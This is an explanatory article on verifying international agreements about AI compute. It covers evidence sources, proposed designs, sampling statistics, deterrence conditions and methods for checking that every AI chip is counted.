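# Which assumptions of AI compute verification can be tested, and how

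## How compute verification works

AI compute verification means checking claims about how a company or a state uses its AI chips. These chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU, are processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks very fast. Operators commonly mount eight of them in a server and join the servers with high-speed cables into a cluster, and a data center houses one or more clusters. Interest in verification comes mostly from proposals for agreements between rival governments that would not take each other's word, though a regulator could use the same methods on companies at home. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the claims that such checks might cover, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, the uses of a finished model and the amount of computing behind it.

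### Why chips, and why training

Chips do two kinds of work on an AI model, training and inference. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users. The largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*), and the chips must exchange data at high speed throughout. Inference needs far less traffic between chips.

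An agreement might restrict training because training is how developers create more capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training while letting people keep using today's AI applications. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a milder agreement, in which each state declares in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, so that development can continue without surprising either side. An agreement could also regulate inference, for instance by requiring companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before deploying it widely.

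Chips are easier to monitor than electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up almost no physical space (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). But finding a data center reveals little about what happens in it. Shavit points out that training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and that the two differ at most in code and data.

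### The prover, the verifier and an example site

The prover is the party that runs the chips and makes claims about their use, and the verifier is the party that checks those claims. Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 AI chips, in 12,500 servers of eight chips each, and says the site runs only inference. The state and the company operating the site are together the prover, and a rival state or an international agency is the verifier. The prover declares what it owns and what each machine did. A declared workload is a computation that the prover reports and describes. Undeclared compute is any chips or computation that the prover leaves out.

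No prover would let the verifier read all its records, because they contain model weights, algorithms and customers' conversations. Arms control negotiators have faced the same problem. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections gave assurance but also created openings for espionage, and *Proving the Negative* treats both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate. To keep the records private, most designs for AI use commitments, which are short cryptographic fingerprints of records. A commitment reveals nothing useful about a record's contents, but if the prover later alters the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.

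Designers also make an assumption about the prover's motives. They usually picture a covert adversary, a prover that cheats only if it expects to escape notice. In Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, the condition for deterrence is

detection probability × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating.

If the chance of detection is one in ten, the prover is deterred only if it would lose more than ten times what it hopes to gain when exposed. The verifier can check samples, since one confirmed violation is enough to expose the prover. The model doesn't cover a state that no longer minds exposure.

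### Four claims to establish

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four subgoals. If all four are met, the prover cannot have broken the rules through large-scale use of AI chips.

| Subgoal | At the example site | One way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Declared uses are accurate | The chips produced the recorded outputs, using the model named in the records | Train a new model and log the hours as customer traffic |
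| 1B. Declared uses comply with the rules | The recorded work is inference, on a model that the agreement permits | Declare an unapproved model openly and hope that nobody checks |
| 2A. Known clusters have no undeclared uses | The records account for all the computing that the 12,500 servers did | Leave some servers' work out of the logs |
| 2B. No undeclared clusters exist | The prover has no other large stock of chips, in the same building or elsewhere | Install a second cluster that no declaration mentions |

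"Large-scale" here roughly means the work that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, so verification at the example site must be precise enough to detect a run of that size. Two thousand chips are 2 percent of the site, or 250 servers, and a method that can account for the site's computing only to within 5 percent could miss a run on that many chips. Baker and colleagues add that governments might prefer a threshold in the hundreds of thousands of chips, since frontier development was already near that scale in early 2025. With that threshold, the example site would matter much less on its own.

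As a rule of thumb, a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal. Suppose the checks on 1A, 1B and 2A would each catch a violation 90 percent of the time, and the search for hidden clusters 20 percent of the time. A prover determined to cheat will build a hidden cluster, so the regime's real detection rate is about 20 percent, however good the equipment at the declared site. But a hidden cluster may cost so much that the prover takes a riskier route. A prover can also split a violation, running 1,000 unreported chips at the declared site and another 1,000 elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against splitting, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall one.

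### Sources of evidence

The same paper groups the possible evidence into six layers. Each layer is a family of similar methods that could in principle cover all four subgoals by itself, so using several provides redundancy.

The first layer consists of functions built into the chips. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which can then log the chip's activity and produce signed reports about it, called attestations. This layer gives the closest view of the work, but the verifier has to trust a chip that the prover holds and that a supplier may have compromised. Insecure chips may also need replacing.

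Two further layers use equipment outside the chips. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, and analysts compare that traffic with the declared workloads. Analog sensors, such as power meters, record physical signs of activity. The verifier uses these readings to estimate how much computing took place and checks whether the declared workloads account for it. Engineers could add either kind of device to existing data centers, though the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

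The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These could start soonest because they need no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people a violation involves and how loyal or practised at lying those people are.

Baker and colleagues based these judgments on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and they say that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. They expect a determined prover to find ways around the chip-based and device-based layers until much more research is done. The six layers are best read as possible sources of evidence.

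### Three designs

Shavit's 2023 proposal, the historical starting point, covers only training. Firmware, the low-level software inside a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of whatever portion of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. The prover keeps a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights. An inspector later examines a random sample of chips, and the prover must produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot. The two parties then check that retraining from the transcript would have led to those weights, without exposing the contents. Governments track chips through the supply chain so that the prover cannot understate how many it has. At the example site, the snapshots should match the finished models that the prover declared, and the prover would have to explain any weights that match none of them. The scheme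 depends heavily on the chip's own logging, and Shavit conceded that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features.

Cankaya's reference architecture for MIRI is designed so that neither side has to rely on a chip that the other side made. Network taps sit on the cables that connect a group of servers to the outside. For inference, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips. With 400 chips per group, the example site would have 250 groups. The taps commit to all the traffic on these cables by sending only fingerprints of it to the verifier. The prover stores the readable data and a list of what each stretch of traffic was. It also recomputes the fingerprints from its own copy to check that the taps leak no secrets.

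To audit the prover afterwards, the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the prover feeds the matching data into a sealed computing room inside its own facility. The room holds at least three separate systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They check the data against the fingerprints, rerun the declared computation and screen it against the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if the systems agree. If the data are missing or do not match their fingerprint, the prover fails the audit. But if the rerun gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and Cankaya leaves the procedure for such cases to negotiators.

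The architecture depends on guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no cable bypasses a tap and that nobody swaps a device. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The draft presents a design for experts to check for mistakes and does not report a working system.

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation for governments. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, outlines the verification steps. The two states take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, of which the project thinks they could find 98.5 percent. They move the chips to licensed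 data centers, install monitoring technology there, and let each other's auditors inspect the sites.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the agreement as having two phases. In the first, new training stops, probably under inference-only verification. The claim made for the example site would matter most in this phase. In the second, training resumes under what the project calls Total Research Transparency, in which companies publish their algorithms and give others access to their models but keep the weights of frontier models closed. The verifier first has to confirm that no training happens, and later that the training is what the developer disclosed.

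*Introducing Plan A* puts the necessary technology one to two years away. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan puts the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. The one-to-two-year figure is therefore a forecast for a development program that has largely yet to begin. Friedman also argues that such a deal could not be "trustless", because the parties would still rely on baseline declarations, inspectors and whoever settles disputes.

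### Where things stand

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, so that slowing down would be an option if it became necessary.

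Engineers have begun to build parts of what such an option would need. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is preparing to pilot network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Both projects are tiny compared with a site of 12,500 servers. The IFP, a US think tank, has recommended building more shared testbeds and a fully verifiable data center.

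Diplomacy on AI has also advanced, but with little movement toward inspections. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, and The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* reports that Washington also proposed a system for notifying each other of certain security incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how this would work. Six American companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence, but it is not legally binding, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that it leaves verification for others to arrange.

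As of early December 2026, no treaty verification regime for AI compute exists, but researchers from the US and China are working on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on November 24, 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues conclude that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take further research and testing.

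## Listing a scheme's assumptions and deciding which can be tested

Suppose the verifier reruns 3,000 sampled records from the example site, every one matches, and the inspectors conclude that the site ran only inference. That conclusion depends on many assumptions besides the matches, and a tester has to list them before judging it.

### Working backwards from the conclusion

To list a scheme's assumptions, the tester starts from its conclusion and asks how it could be false while the evidence stayed the same. The first answers, drawn from the subgoals that Baker and colleagues set out, are false records, unrecorded work on known servers, and undeclared servers. The tester then asks how each of these could happen unnoticed. A server could do unrecorded work if its data reached the outside without crossing a tap, or if the tap fingerprinted the data wrongly. The tap could do that because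 its design is faulty, or because somebody replaced it after the last inspection. Each line of questioning ends when the tester reaches a statement that someone could check directly, or one that nobody could.

Each piece of evidence adds at least two assumptions to the list: that the prover could not have tampered with it, and that the claims based on it are accurate. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the verifier checks both. The second needs its own check because even untampered evidence can mislead. For example, a genuine power reading can still be a poor guide to what a chip was doing.

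Some assumptions appear where a paper sets its scope. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that the vast majority of AI chips have been found and are being monitored, then discusses checks on chip use. Cankaya leaves secure installation out of scope and assumes that the prover can communicate with a group of servers only through a tapped link. These limits are sensible for a paper, but anyone who uses the scheme also relies on the assumptions.

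In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) listed their assumptions and calculated how much some of them change the result. They asked how much hidden computing a power meter could miss on an Nvidia A100 chip, assuming that nobody can forge the readings and that the declared work really ran. If the verifier also checks the number format of the declared work, the worst-case bound on hidden computing is 1.16 times the chip's capacity in that format. The bound can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. Letting the verifier rerun the declared work lowers the bound to 0.34. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must use as much energy per operation as two AI computations that the team measured, and to 0.059 with a narrower range for the chip's idle power as well.

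Most of the improvement comes from added assumptions. One of these, that the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, cannot currently be met because no deployable method can observe that speed. Without this knowledge, rerunning the work does not help, and the bound stays near 1.

For the example site, the list might look like this. The second row covers more than the site itself, because knowing that the site runs only inference would provide little assurance if the prover trained models elsewhere.

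| Assumption | What would show it false | Where it can be tested |
|---|---|---|
| The 12,500 declared servers are all the AI servers at the site | Inspectors find a server missing from the declaration | At the site, repeatedly |
| The prover has no other large stock of chips | Sales records, satellite images or informants point to one | Across the supply chain and the country, as an estimate |
| Every cable out of a server group passes through a tap | Inspectors find a cable that bypasses it | At the site, repeatedly |
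| The taps fingerprint traffic correctly | A tap produces the wrong fingerprint for known traffic | On a bench |
| Little data escapes by radio, sound or power line | Testers get more data out unnoticed than the limit allows | On a bench and at the site, as an upper limit |
| Nobody swaps or alters a device after installation | A broken seal, an unfamiliar part or a gap in the camera footage | Seals on a bench, installed devices at the site |
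| Sensors raise an alarm when training hides among inference | A staged training run passes without an alarm | On a bench, then at a pilot site |
| Rerunning a record exposes a false one | A staged false record passes | On a bench |
| The prover cannot foresee which records the verifier will pick | The prover's guesses beat chance | On a bench |
| The verifier's processors in the audit room have no hidden flaws | Someone finds a flaw | Nowhere, since a failed search does not rule one out |
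| The prover would rather comply than be caught | The prover cheats and accepts exposure | Nowhere |

### What makes a test decisive

A test is decisive if either result would settle the question for a reasonable verifier. That takes four conditions:

- The assumption has observable consequences. If training and inference drew current in identical patterns, a current sensor could not tell them apart.
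- Testers can plant a violation, meaning that they stage a breach themselves. A monitor that has only ever watched honest work may be quiet because it is unable to detect anything.
- Testers know the true answer. Without it they cannot compute the detection rate, which is the share of real violations that the system flags, or the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest behaviour that it flags by mistake.
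- The result carries over to the real site, which has different chips, other workloads, far more machines and a prover that may be working hard to avoid detection.

The experiment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) meets the first three. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and fitted a statistical model to the current the chip drew while idle or running inference. The monitor raises an alarm when the current departs from that pattern. On the test day, the chip ran 192 planted episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternating with declared inference. The recording cut four short. The monitor detected the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

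The experiment is weakest on the fourth condition. The workloads used a small model of 168 million parameters, and nobody adapted the disguises to the detector. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is tolerable on one chip. If all 100,000 chips at the example site had monitors with the same rate, the verifier would receive more than 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too little data to establish the rate, but a site that large would need a far lower rate or a way to combine alarms.

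Kimpson also tested what happens when someone sets the monitor up badly. When all the recordings left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip sat idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because the verifier can see that something is wrong. In another setup, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included idle time, but those that defined normal work did not. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so the verifier could not tell this silent failure from an honest site.

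A positive control can expose such a monitor. Testers run plain, undisguised training and check whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of the training, and the silent one flagged 0.17 percent. But the control has to resemble the violation the monitor is meant to catch. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold, the monitor missed one run it had previously detected, in which training shared the chip with inference. It still flagged more than 99.66 percent of plain training, so it would have passed the control.

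### Sorting the assumptions

The table for the example site contains four kinds of assumption, which call for different kinds of work.

| Kind | At the example site | What the work produces |
|---|---|---|
| Testable in advance on a bench | Taps fingerprint correctly; sensors flag hidden training; reruns expose false records; the sample is unpredictable | Detection and false-alarm rates for the methods tested |
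| Needs continual checks in operation | All servers on site are declared; all cables pass through taps; nobody has swapped a device | A result that is good until the next opportunity to change something |
| Can only be estimated | Chips held elsewhere; data escaping by radio, sound or power line | A range or an upper limit |
| No test settles it | No hidden flaws in the verifier's processors; the prover fears exposure | Reasons for belief, or a redesign that needs less trust |

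An assumption can belong to more than one row. For example, testers can find out on a bench how hard a seal is to defeat, but only an inspector at the site can see whether a particular seal is intact. Estimates are also useful when certainty is unavailable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that statistical checks on a model's outputs can limit how much data a prover smuggles out in them, but cannot reduce it to zero. This may satisfy the verifier if the limit is low enough.

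Cankaya's draft for MIRI sorts the physical security of a site by how often someone should look at it:

- Monitored continuously: the outside perimeter, the people who enter and the devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, and any suspicious radio or acoustic signals.
- Inspected occasionally, by random sample: seals, the simple optical parts that control where data can flow, the sensors' behaviour, and who made each device.
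- Always untrusted, even after inspection: any processor that the party relying on it did not make at home, and any software that is neither home-made nor open to mathematical proof.

The first two groups divide up the continual checks, which helps an inspectorate decide where to assign its staff. The third group overlaps with the assumptions that no test can settle. MIRI's list does not include bench tests or estimates because it covers only physical security and inspection.

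Cankaya's design handles untrusted processors in the audit room, where separately sourced systems have to agree. This replaces an untestable assumption with a weaker one, that no single attacker has compromised all the systems in the same way. That assumption still needs to be justified, because similar designs can share a flaw.

Another way to handle an untestable assumption is to suppose the worst. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues made the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training across many small data centers with little loss, that algorithms may improve so fast that far fewer chips suffice, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under milder ones. On this basis, they judged that states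 could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. This is an expert judgment about a development program, and bench tests would still have to confirm the program's parts.

Ratings of technical maturity may be a poor shortcut for deciding which assumptions can be tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and ties four ratings to technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from a basic idea to a working system.

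| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Physical inspection; coarse power monitoring |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Chip registries; location tracking by software |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Counting operations on the chip; proof of how a model was trained |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval |

Ansari found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, on-chip counting would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

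The ratings come from published literature and describe whether a mechanism exists, not whether it withstands cheating. Software that classifies workloads is rated deployable in cooperative settings, where it has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy. But in April 2026 Ansari found no systematic test of such software against deliberate evasion, and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training by power use. Kimpson's experiment has since begun to fill both gaps, for one chip.

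Ansari also distinguishes between possible attackers. A company trying to avoid fees would mostly attack software, and a well-funded group might also measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets. A state could open up and edit individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, so the greater danger is a flaw inserted at the factory that affects a whole production run. Ansari argues that when the attacker is a state, hardware should be tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find. Each entry in the list of assumptions therefore needs to include the attacker that the seal or chip has to withstand.

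### What a clean result proves

Random sampling is the verifier's main economy. Suppose a fraction f of the records is false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 2 percent of the example site's records are false, 150 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The formula for this chance does not include the total number of records, so the chance is the same for a million records as for a billion.

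The formula holds only if a check always recognises a false record. If it does so half the time, f effectively falls from 2 to 1 percent, and the same 150 checks have about a 78 percent chance of catching at least one false record. Bench tests with planted false records can measure how often a check recognises them.

A related calculation bounds the miss rate of a detector that catches all n planted violations. If its true miss rate were m, it would catch all n with probability (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for m gives the 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate, which is approximately 3/n. For ten catches out of ten, the bound is about 26 percent (the approximation is rough for small n). For Kimpson's 188 out of 188, it is 1.6 percent.

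The same arithmetic limits the share of false records after a clean audit, as Cankaya's figures show:

| Records checked | Chance of a find if 1% are false | Chance of a find if 0.1% are false | Upper bound on the false share if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.10% |

These numbers hold even against a clever prover because the verifier supplies the randomness. The prover chooses which records to falsify, but it must commit to the full set of records before learning which ones the verifier will sample. It can still keep f very small, though this is a poor option if the violation needs thousands of chips for months. It can also leave the work out of the records entirely, in which case sampling them won't detect it.

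The bound on a detector's miss rate applies to future violations only if they and the planted ones are effectively random draws from the same set, and a real prover does not choose its method at random. Suppose a detector always catches nine of ten ways to hide training and never catches the tenth. If testers plant 188 violations using only those nine, the detector catches them all, and the bound on its miss rate is 1.6 percent. If they use all ten methods equally often, they find a miss rate of about 10 percent. But if a prover discovers the tenth method and uses it, the detector misses every violation.

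Kimpson's 188 episodes all used one method, alternating between training and inference, so the bound of 1.6 percent applies only to that method. Kimpson also tested other disguises in separate recordings, and the detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training in each. But detection rates can differ widely between disguises. Kimpson notes that a classifier built by Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent detection in general and 43 percent against one disguise. More trials of the same method would lower the bound, 3/n, for that method only. A tester should report results separately for each method, show the worst result prominently, and have a red team look for methods that nobody has listed.

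### What deterrence requires

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the idea of a covert adversary for cryptographic protocols in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from private data. Each protocol has a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. The definition includes p because a party that behaves honestly 99 percent of the time cannot be caught cheating more than 1 percent of the time. Testers of compute verification should therefore measure detection per attempted violation, since a rate per year would also depend on how often the prover attempts violations.

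Cankaya's condition for deterrence is d × C > G, where d is the chance of detection, C the penalty for being caught and G the gain from cheating. This version applies when a cheater keeps the gain after exposure, as a state would if it had already trained a model and copied the weights. Aumann and Lindell define a stronger form of security in which a caught cheater gets nothing, and they compare the weaker form to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. If exposure wipes out the gain, the condition relaxes to d × C > (1 − d) × G. If d is one half, the penalty must exceed twice the gain in the first case but only the gain in the second. Catching a covert training run before it finishes therefore deters cheating more than catching it afterwards.

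Aumann and Lindell require that honest parties announce cheating only when it has happened. Compute verification cannot guarantee this yet, because a mismatch may be a technical fault. Cankaya points out that a prover who can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. The d in the condition is therefore the chance that the system flags a violation and investigators can attribute it to the prover. If the system flags 90 percent of violations and investigators can attribute a third of those to the prover, d is 0.3, and the cost of exposure must be more than 3.3 times the gain, instead of the 1.1 times needed if they could attribute every flagged violation.

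Tests can measure only d of the three terms, and they give only an upper limit on it, because the prover may know a method that the testers missed. Cankaya concedes that the prover can also rehearse attacks in secret on a replica of the equipment and use only those that work reliably. The prover may then know its chances better than the verifier does. Cankaya proposes layering the defenses so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once on every attempt. C and G depend on what a hidden model would be worth and on how other governments would respond to its discovery, and the prover's own estimates of them are the ones that matter.

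## Testing whether every chip is counted

Chip accounting means keeping a complete record of how many AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them. It assumes that every declared chip is where the record places it and that no chips exist outside the record. The second assumption is harder to test because an inspector looking for undeclared chips has no entry to start from. At the example site, the prover declares 100,000 chips by serial number, so an inspector can ask to see any of them, but chips in a hidden cluster on the other side of the country would not be on that list.

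### Matching factory and sales records

The cheapest check compares records that different companies keep. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers this feasible because so few companies make AI chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three firms produce that memory. A verifier could record each chip at the factory, follow its serial number through testing, packaging, sale and installation, and check that the totals agree at every step. Each chip design also needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so the memory makers' deliveries provide a second count of chips.

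To test the matching, testers could delete 500 serial numbers from one distributor's ledger and see how many the verifier notices. Returned and replaced chips would cause innocent mismatches, which testers could use to measure the false-alarm rate. In a harder test, they would leave every serial number intact but use a front company as the buyer. The ledgers would then match even though the chips had gone to someone else.

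No one appears to have published a trial of this kind. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78 percent) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

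A verifier with access to company ledgers should do better than Epoch AI, which works from public information and has to estimate Nvidia's chip sales from the company's revenue, for example. Most of the world's stock is also easy to assign to owners. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of global AI computing power. Chips held by the many small owners and resellers are harder to assign. Even a complete list of owners would not show which building each chip is in.

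### Checking serial numbers on site

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to confirm where chips are. Inspectors visit the data center, count the chips, and set up cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately if the prover lets the inspectors in.

Testers can plant a discrepancy by having the operator remove some chips and leave their entries in the declaration. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at the example site are missing, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, by the sampling formula given earlier. This holds only if the checks are independent. A prover would probably remove whole eight-chip servers, 125 of them for 1,000 chips. An inspector who saves time by reading all eight chips in each of only 38 servers will have checked 304 chips, but with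 only a 32 percent chance of finding any missing. The 300 serial numbers should therefore be spread over almost 300 servers.

These checks cannot detect undeclared chips. If the prover has installed 1,000 of them in the same hall, the 300 declared chips that inspectors check can still all be in their places. To find the extra chips, inspectors have to choose positions on the floor at random and look up whatever they find there in the declaration. If 1,000 of the 101,000 chips are undeclared, 300 checks of this kind again have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But this only covers rooms that the inspectors know about and can enter.

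A prover can also show the same chips twice. Suppose it has declared two sites but has 5,000 fewer chips than it declared. It could show a full count at one site, wait for the inspectors to leave, and truck chips to the other. Simultaneous inspections would prevent this, as would seals and cameras that work between visits. A good test should therefore include moving chips between sites without telling the inspectors. It should also include a few chips with false labels, since serial numbers are only useful if they belong to the chips that carry them.

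### Locating chips by signal delay

A verifier can check a chip's location without a visit. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a private key stored inside the chip and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply with a round trip of 1 millisecond comes from at most 100 km away. A cautious verifier would allow 150 km, because radio signals travel faster than signals in fiber. Repeating the check from servers in several places narrows down the chip's location.

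Errors mostly make a chip seem farther away than it is, because slow equipment or a roundabout cable can delay a reply, but no reply can travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is ambiguous. If a chip whose location was reported truthfully takes 10 milliseconds to answer a server in the same city, the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 1,000 to 1,500 km of the server.

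Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness. If the prover extracts the key, another computer can answer from the approved location while the chip is elsewhere. They suggest that the method could work on newly made chips, or on existing chips through a second processor added next to them. They see an advantage in the fact that the method may reveal only a chip's general location.

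Two tests are useful for checking methods that locate chips by signal delay. In the first, testers move a chip 1,000 km without telling the verifier and see whether this raises an alarm. In the second, they leave the chip in place and overload the network to measure how often congestion causes false alarms. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introduction by a policy research institute, compares several methods and discusses what a secure version would need. However, there seem to be no public measurements of how accurately signal delay locates AI chips in working data centers. The physics suggests that it could distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, which is more than 1,000 km away, but not one warehouse from another in the same city. It also can't locate a chip that is switched off.

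### Power accounting

In power accounting, the verifier measures how much electricity the whole site draws and checks whether the declared chips account for it. At 10 kW a server, the 12,500 servers at the example site should draw about 125 MW, or 1.25 kW per chip. A 1 percent meter error is 1.25 MW, enough to run 125 servers, so it could hide about 1,000 chips.

The verifier's estimate of how much power the declared equipment needs is probably a larger source of error than the meter. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 70 MW alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network switches. The figure of 10 kW a server implies a total of 125 MW. If the verifier expected 150 MW and the declared equipment needed only 125 MW, the prover could run another 20,000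 chips without exceeding the expected total.

| Error | Power left unexplained | Chips it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| The meter reads 1 percent low | 1.25 MW | 1,000 |
| Declared servers average 9.5 kW instead of 10 kW | 6.25 MW | 5,000 |
| The verifier expects 150 MW and the declared equipment needs 125 MW | 25 MW | 20,000 |

The verifier should therefore measure the power that the declared servers draw on site, under their actual workloads. This is still difficult because a chip's power draw changes with its workload. Baker and colleagues list predicting the power that a given workload should use on a given cluster among the open research problems, along with designing or identifying suitable sensors.

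To test power accounting, the operator switches on undeclared servers at times unknown to the verifier, starting with 1,000 chips and reducing the number until the verifier stops noticing. The operator should then repeat the trial while slowing the declared servers enough to keep total power use constant. A single meter on the main supply would miss this, but meters on each rack might detect it. No results from such a trial appear to be public. Unlike serial number checks that start from the declaration, power accounting can reveal extra chips, but only if they are running on a supply that the verifier meters.

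### Estimating how many chips are on no list

Two lists of chips from independent sources can be used to estimate how many chips nobody has declared or found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population they marked the first time. Similarly, the share of chips on the second list that also appear on the first indicates what share of all chips the first list covers.

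Suppose that one list, compiled from sales records, contains 9,000 chips, and another, compiled from inspections and informants, contains 8,000. By comparing serial numbers, the verifier finds that 7,200 chips are on both. The inspection list thus includes 7,200 of the 9,000 chips on the sales list, or 80 percent. If it also includes 80 percent of all the chips that exist, its 8,000 entries imply a total of 10,000. In general, for lists of sizes a and b that share m chips,

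estimated total = a × b / m.

The two lists together name 9,000 + 8,000 − 7,200 = 9,800 different chips, so an estimated 200 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a chip neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This assumption fails for hidden chips, because a prover who buys through a front company to stay out of the sales records will also keep the chips away from inspectors. Suppose the prover hides another 2,000 chips this way, so that they appear on neither list. The true total is then 12,000, with 2,200 chips on neither list. But the lists and their overlap are unchanged, so the estimate is still 10,000.

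The estimate is too low even if the lists include some of the concealed chips. For example, owners might hold 9,000 chips openly and conceal another 3,000. Suppose the sales list includes 90 percent of the open chips and 30 percent of the concealed ones, and the inspection list includes 80 percent and 20 percent. The lists then contain 9,000 and 7,800 chips, of which 6,660 appear on both. This gives an estimate of about 10,540, when the true total is 12,000.

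This is dangerous because the result looks precise. In the original example, the usual formula for random error gives a 95 percent interval of about 33 chips on either side of 10,000. That interval accounts only for random error, so it would be just as narrow if 2,000 chips were hidden.

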